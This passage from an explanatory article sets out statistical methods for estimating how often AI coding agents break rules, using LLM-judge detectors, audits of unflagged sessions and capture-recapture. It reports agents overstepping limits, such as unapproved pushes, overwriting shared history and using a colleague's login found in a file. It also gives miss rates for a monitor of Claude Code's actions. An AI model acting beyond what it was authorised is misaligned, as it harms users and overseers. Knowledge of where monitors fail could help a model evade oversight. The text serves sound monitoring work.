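The cost of an LLM judge depends mainly on how much it reads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team has 10,000 sessions a month, averaging 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and its judge costs $5 per million tokens. Judging every session costs $2,500, and having a sceptic reread the 2.4% that are flagged adds about $60. Judging a random tenth costs $250, but if 19 of those 1,000 sessions contain a violation, the 95% interval for the violation rate runs from about 1.1%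 to 3.0%. A better way to save on the push rule is to have a program first pick out the sessions with a push to main. If those make up 15% of the total, the judge can read them all for $375.

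## Measuring the detector's errors and correcting the count

Suppose a team's agents complete 10,000 sessions in a month, and 200 of them (2%) contain a violation. If the team's detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, it would produce the following results.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 196 | 356 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,604 | 9,644 |
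| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 3.56% of sessions, nearly twice the true rate of 2%, even though it misses a fifth of the violations. Only 45% of its flags are correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) states that when violations are rare, false positives distort the measured rate more than misses do. Here, false positives add 1.96 percentage points to the measured rate, while misses subtract 0.4.

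The team sees only the 356 flags. To work out the true count of 200, it needs to know the detector's false positive and false negative rates.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let p be the share of sessions the detector flags, v the true violation rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The recorded-rate formula for human reports also applies to a detector, with Se as the noticing probability and 1 − Sp as the chance of a false record:

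p = v × Se + (1 − v) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for v gives

v = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the example, it gives (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 ÷ 0.78 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. The table shows what the team would calculate from the same 356 flags if it assumed other values.

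| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 0.7% |
| 96% | −0.6% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the expected number of false flags by 98, about half the number of real violations, and can turn an estimate of 2% into 0.7%. A negative estimate means that the assumed specificity is too low, because at that specificity the detector would have produced more than 356 false flags. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% would give an estimate of 2.3% or 1.8%.

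The correction also fails if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. A gate that flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

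The LLM judge in this system had flagged many of the problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But the gate didn't use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed check. A team should therefore measure sensitivity on the count it publishes, since a judge can flag a violation that is never counted.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

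Teams estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which consists of sessions that both people and the detector have judged. The set is usually small, so the estimates have a margin of error, and the corrected rate inherits it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − v)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + v² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

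Here n is the number of sessions the detector judged, m₀ is the number of calibration sessions without a violation, and m₁ is the number with one. The three terms in the square brackets reflect the uncertainty in the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity.

Suppose people label 600 random sessions, find violations in 12, and estimate the detector's sensitivity at about 80% and its specificity at about 98%. The 95% interval for the violation rate (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) then runs from 0.4% to 3.6%. A team that treated those two estimates as exact would report an interval of 1.5% to 2.5%.

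Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more compliant sessions would reduce it most. Teams often build test sets with equal numbers of violations and compliant sessions, but when a team can choose the mix, a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues gives about nine compliant sessions for every violation in this example.

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which is false if one user contributes 50 sessions with the same instruction file. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this dependence by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew a new sample of 82 papers with replacement, keeping all the comparisons from one paper together. It drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity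 from their likely range, then applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The spread of the 10,000 results gave the interval. A team measuring agents could resample users or projects instead of papers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the detector's rate without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The team has people label a random sample of sessions, calculates how far the detector's rate in that sample exceeds the human rate, and subtracts the difference from the detector's overall rate. For example, if the detector flags 3.56% of sessions both in the sample and overall, and people find violations in 2% of the sample, the team subtracts 1.56 points from the overall rate and gets 2%.

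A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the detector only to adjust them:

v = human rate in the sample + λ × (detector's overall rate − detector's rate in the sample)

This is ordinary PPI when λ is 1, and it ignores the detector when λ is 0. The best value in between depends on how well the detector's verdicts track the human ones, and is about 0.42 in the worked example.

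Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with a random sample and enough data, PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen. Applying their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues to the worked example, with 600 random sessions labelled by people, gives these margins of error.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
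| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.6 |
| PPI | ±1.3 |
| Human labels alone | ±1.1 |
| PPI++ | ±0.9 |

Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the detector and counting the violations in the 600 sessions. The detector makes more errors (236) than there are violations (200), so correcting for those errors introduces more uncertainty than the extra sessions remove. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they compared seven LLM judges with human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge was accurate enough.

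### Reusing old error rates

PPI can go wrong if the labelled sample comes from a different period than the sessions being measured. Suppose the team labels its sample in January, when the violation rate is 2%, and the rate rises to 4% by June. The detector's error rates stay the same, so it flags 5.12% of June's sessions. Rogan-Gladen with January's error rates gives the correct 4%. PPI subtracts 1.56 points, the gap between January's flagged rate and its violation rate, and gives 3.6%. PPI++ gives 2.7% because it relies mostly on January's human labels.

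The error is much larger if someone has deliberately filled the calibration set with violations. Suppose half of its sessions contain a violation, so that the detector flags 41% of them and human labelers flag 50%. PPI would then add the nine-point difference to the detector's rate in deployment and report 12.6% when the true rate is 2%. PPI therefore suits teams that label a fresh random sample for each period, while Rogan-Gladen can use an older or specially assembled set.

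Even the Rogan-Gladen correction requires the detector to have the same error rates in the validation sample as in the sessions being counted. The rates may differ if June's sessions are longer, or if a new model describes its actions differently. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends estimating the error rates from a current validation sample, drawn in the same way as the main sample.

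Comparisons between agents are especially prone to error when the detector's error rates differ between them. Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 2% of sessions and agent B in 1.5%. The detector's specificity is 98% on A's sessions but only 97% on B's, perhaps because B writes longer explanations that are harder to classify. The detector flags about 4.2% of B's sessions. If the team corrects this figure with the error rates it measured on A, it estimates B's rate at 2.8%, which makes B look worse than A even though B breaks the rule less often.

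Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, using LLM judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, one comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each model. The correction divides by J, so a mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more as J shrinks. One judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's biology answers but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, on the other's.

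A high J doesn't make the correction reliable when violations are rare. The detector in the worked example has a J of 0.78, higher than any in Fiedler's biology and mathematics tests, and its corrected rate still has a margin of ±1.6 points.

### Reading the flagged and unflagged sessions

Many teams check a detector only by reviewing the cases it flags. As with a ledger of human reports, this gives the precision but not the sensitivity. With the 160 correct flags here, the sensitivity would be 80% if the detector had missed 40 violations and 29% if it had missed 400.

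*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem in research that used a language model to label job postings as remote or not. The labels passed a precision check, but the misses were concentrated in the groups of postings most likely to be remote, where they did the most harm. In those groups, up to 26% of the postings without the label were remote. A detector of violations could similarly do well overall but miss many violations in one department or one kind of task.

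Reading all the flags does settle the specificity. The 196 false flags come from roughly 9,800 compliant sessions, so the specificity is 98.0% if the detector missed 40 violations and 97.9% if it missed 400. The team can therefore rule out a specificity of 97%, which would have given a very different corrected rate.

To estimate how many violations the detector missed, people have to read a random sample of the 9,644 unflagged sessions. Suppose they read 300 and find no violation. If 1% of the unflagged sessions contained one, the chance of drawing 300 clean sessions would be about 5% (0.99^300). The 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged sessions with a violation is therefore about 1%, or 96 sessions. Assuming the 160 violations the detector caught are confirmed, its sensitivity could be as low as 160 ÷ (160 + 96), or about 63%.

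An audit can find no missed violations even when the detector has missed some. In the example, the detector misses 40 violations, and 28% of such audits would find none of them. If the reviewers had found one, the best estimate would have been 32 missed violations, with a 95% interval from 1 to about 178.

Reading the flagged sessions and the 300 unflagged ones puts the violation rate between 1.6% (the 160 confirmed) and 2.6% (160 plus 96). Across repeated audits, this method would have a margin of about ±0.7 points for 656 sessions read. That is a smaller margin than any of the four methods in the previous table, for slightly more work. The method is a form of stratified sampling, which samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains its advantage over a simple random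 sample, which gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of a rare defect.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the labels alone establish from what the sampling method adds. Here, the labels show only that between 160 and 9,504 sessions contain a violation, since nobody has read the other 9,344. The upper limit of 256 holds only because the draw was random, giving every unflagged session the same chance of selection. If the reviewers had picked short sessions to save time, the limit would apply only to short sessions.

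The team also has to finalise the detector before anyone reads the audit sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) warns that the guarantee no longer holds if someone chooses the detector after seeing the labels. A team that finds a missed violation and rewrites its rubric to catch it will need a new random sample to measure the revised detector.

Reviewers also miss violations. If they recognise only 80% of the violations in the sessions they read, the limit rises from 96 to 120 and the lowest plausible sensitivity falls to 57%. The team can estimate the share reviewers recognise by adding some confirmed violations to the audit sample without telling them.

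An audit works much better when it covers only sessions in which the rule applied, because reviewers don't read sessions where a violation was impossible. Suppose the violations are unapproved pushes to main, and a program finds that only 1,500 of the 10,000 sessions contain a push. The detector judges only those and flags the same 356, leaving 1,144 unflagged. If reviewers read 300 of these, the same amount of work as before, and find no violations, the upper limit on missed violations is about 11 and the sensitivity is at least about 94%.

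### Planted violations

Because real violations are rare, testers often plant artificial ones and count how many the detector finds. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this alongside his test on 47 real outdated statements. He inserted 20 errors, such as wrong file paths and renamed scripts, into a copy of his documentation and hid the edits from the version history. Each of three models then audited the documentation three times.

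| Model | Planted errors found | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 41% |

All three models found a much larger share of the planted errors. The planted errors also gave a different ranking, with Opus slightly ahead of Sonnet, although Sonnet did better on the real ones. (Opus delegated its file reading to Haiku, which may have hurt it.)

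Detection depended heavily on the kind of error. Across all nine runs, the models found 27 of 27 wrong schedules for an automated job and 25 of 27 renamed identifiers, which a comparison with another file would expose, but only 6 of 18 wrong descriptions of what a script does. People who plant errors tend to choose ones with a clear right answer, which are often the easiest to detect.

The real gap may be even wider, because an earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47 real errors, which skewed the answer key toward errors that a language model can find. But the test was small, with only 20 planted errors in one person's repository, and it measured detection of stale documentation rather than rule-breaking. The reason for the gap probably applies to violations too, though the gap may be a different size.

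Calibrating on planted cases would bias the corrected rate downwards. Suppose the worked example's detector catches 80% of planted violations but only 50% of real ones. It would flag 100 real violations and 196 compliant sessions, or 2.96% of all sessions. Correcting that figure with a sensitivity of 80% gives 1.2%, when the true rate is 2%.

Repeated runs also found fewer additional errors than their separate results would suggest. If the three Sonnet runs had missed real errors independently, together they would have found about 87% of them instead of 64%. With independent misses, all nine runs together would have missed less than one of the 47 errors, instead of 12. Because runs tend to miss the same errors, a team can't calculate their combined sensitivity by multiplying their miss rates. It can instead treat the runs as a single detector and audit the sessions that none of them flagged.

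### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates, measured on several kinds of test material, for the program that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The rates in the first two rows date from March 2026 and those in the last two from August, after further development.

| Test material | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% |
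| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in paid testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Not stated | 7% |

The miss rate on real actions in March was three times the rate on synthetic ones. Part of the gap comes from a difference in subject, since leaking data is only one way to exceed the user's authority. The real set is also small, so the 95% interval for its miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. But in most of the real misses, the program recognised that the action was dangerous and wrongly took something the user had said as permission, an error that synthetic tests could easily leave out. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorise overwriting shared history. Anthropic cautions that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic".

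Even the 17% may be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are not in the set, and the program may miss a larger share of those.

The March figures also show that a single measure of quality can mislead when violations are rare. The program's first stage, a fast filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviewed the blocked actions, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The filter alone scores slightly better on Youden's J (0.85 against 0.83). But if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the filter would block about 93 dangerous and 8,500 harmless actions out of 100,000, while the full program would block 83 dangerous and 400 harmless ones. The full program would therefore be much better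 for counting violations, although five in six of its blocks would still be false alarms.

### Continuing real sessions

Continuing real sessions may produce better test material. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took recorded coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model write the user's next messages and the tools' responses. The model steered the sessions towards situations where the agent might overstep. In one, the agent's own login failed, but a colleague's login was in a nearby file. In another, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked.

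A judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model had built from scratch 29% of the time. The agents voiced uncertainty about whether they were being tested in 5 of 900 continuations, and never stated outright that they were.

Lim and Neo used this method to test agents, but it could also test detectors if people labeled the continuations and compared their labels with the detector's verdicts. Unlike in tests with planted errors, the agent itself commits the violation in its own way and gives its own explanation. The violation also follows a long stretch of ordinary work, which the detector has to read too.

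The realism scores come from an AI judge and are based on only ten source sessions, and a realistic session doesn't guarantee that its violations are as hard to detect as natural ones. Each continuation had at most three exchanges between the user and the agent. Depending on the agent, only 1 to 6 of 100 continuations led to misuse of the colleague's login, so collecting enough examples of violations this rare would take many continuations. Continuations could supplement but not replace an audit of unflagged sessions, which tests the detector on the team's own work.

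### Combining human reports with a detector

A team that has both user reports and a detector can estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose users report 40 genuine violations in a month. In the same sessions, the detector finds 60 violations that reviewers confirm, and users also reported 20 of those.

The detector found 20 of the 40 violations that users noticed, which suggests a sensitivity of 50%. If so, the 60 violations it found are half of the total, and about 120 exist (40 × 60 ÷ 20). The two lists together contain 80 different violations, so about 40 are on neither. Ecologists use this two-source estimate, called capture-recapture, to count animals. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 90 to 146, accounting only for sampling error.

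The calculation assumes that violations users notice are no easier for the detector to find than other violations. This is usually false, because users and the detector will both easily notice a deleted folder but may both miss a skipped test. The table gives an invented example with the same totals.

| | True number | Users recorded | Detector found | Both | Two-source estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
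| Conspicuous violations | 40 | 20 | 32 | 16 | 40 |
| Inconspicuous violations | 140 | 20 | 28 | 4 | 140 |
| All violations | 180 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 120 |

The overall estimate is 120, a third below the true 180. Most of the overlap comes from conspicuous violations, which makes the detector look more sensitive than it is. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total, but in practice no team can sort its violations this precisely, so some bias will remain.

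Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides a check on the two-source estimate. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught 143 and the automatic reviewer caught 937, with 137 caught by both. The estimated total is therefore 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978 commands, which implies that 35 escaped both, but 110 actually did. The estimated total is only 7% too low because the reviewer caught most of the commands by itself, but the number that escaped both is about three times the estimate.

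The dependence can be stronger if the detector's designers took their examples from user complaints, as Meta's did. The estimate can also be too high if users mostly notice problems on the screen and the detector mostly finds forbidden commands, because few violations will then be on both lists. Poor matching also raises the estimate, from 120 to 160 if the team fails to recognise 5 of the 20 shared violations as the same event. If a team has the resources to audit unflagged sessions, the audit is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the two lists are related.

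### What a published compliance figure should state

A reader can judge a compliance figure only if its publisher explains how it was produced. The table lists what to state, with entries for the worked example. Some details in those entries are made up and appear here for the first time.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and the definition of a violation | No push to main without written approval; each approval covers one push |
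| The agent, model version, period and supervision | One coding agent, one model version, March; no approval prompts |
| Coverage | Traces from 10,000 of 11,200 sessions (89%) |
| The unit and denominator | Sessions with at least one violation, as a share of all sessions with a trace |
| The detector version, and whether anything blocked violations | Version 3; no blocking |
| The raw count | 356 flagged sessions (3.56%) |
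| The review of flags | Two people read all 356 and confirmed 160; they first disagreed on 14 |
| The audit of unflagged sessions | 300 of 9,644, chosen at random; no violations found |
| Sensitivity and specificity, and the material used to measure them | At least 63% and about 98%, from the same month's sessions |
| The estimated rate, its range and the method | 1.6% to 2.6% of sessions, from confirmed flags plus the audit's 95% upper limit |

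To compare agents or periods, the team needs all of these entries for each one, including separate error rates. If nobody has audited the unflagged sessions, the team can still publish the 160 confirmed violations as a minimum, but it can't claim that the other 9,840 sessions complied.
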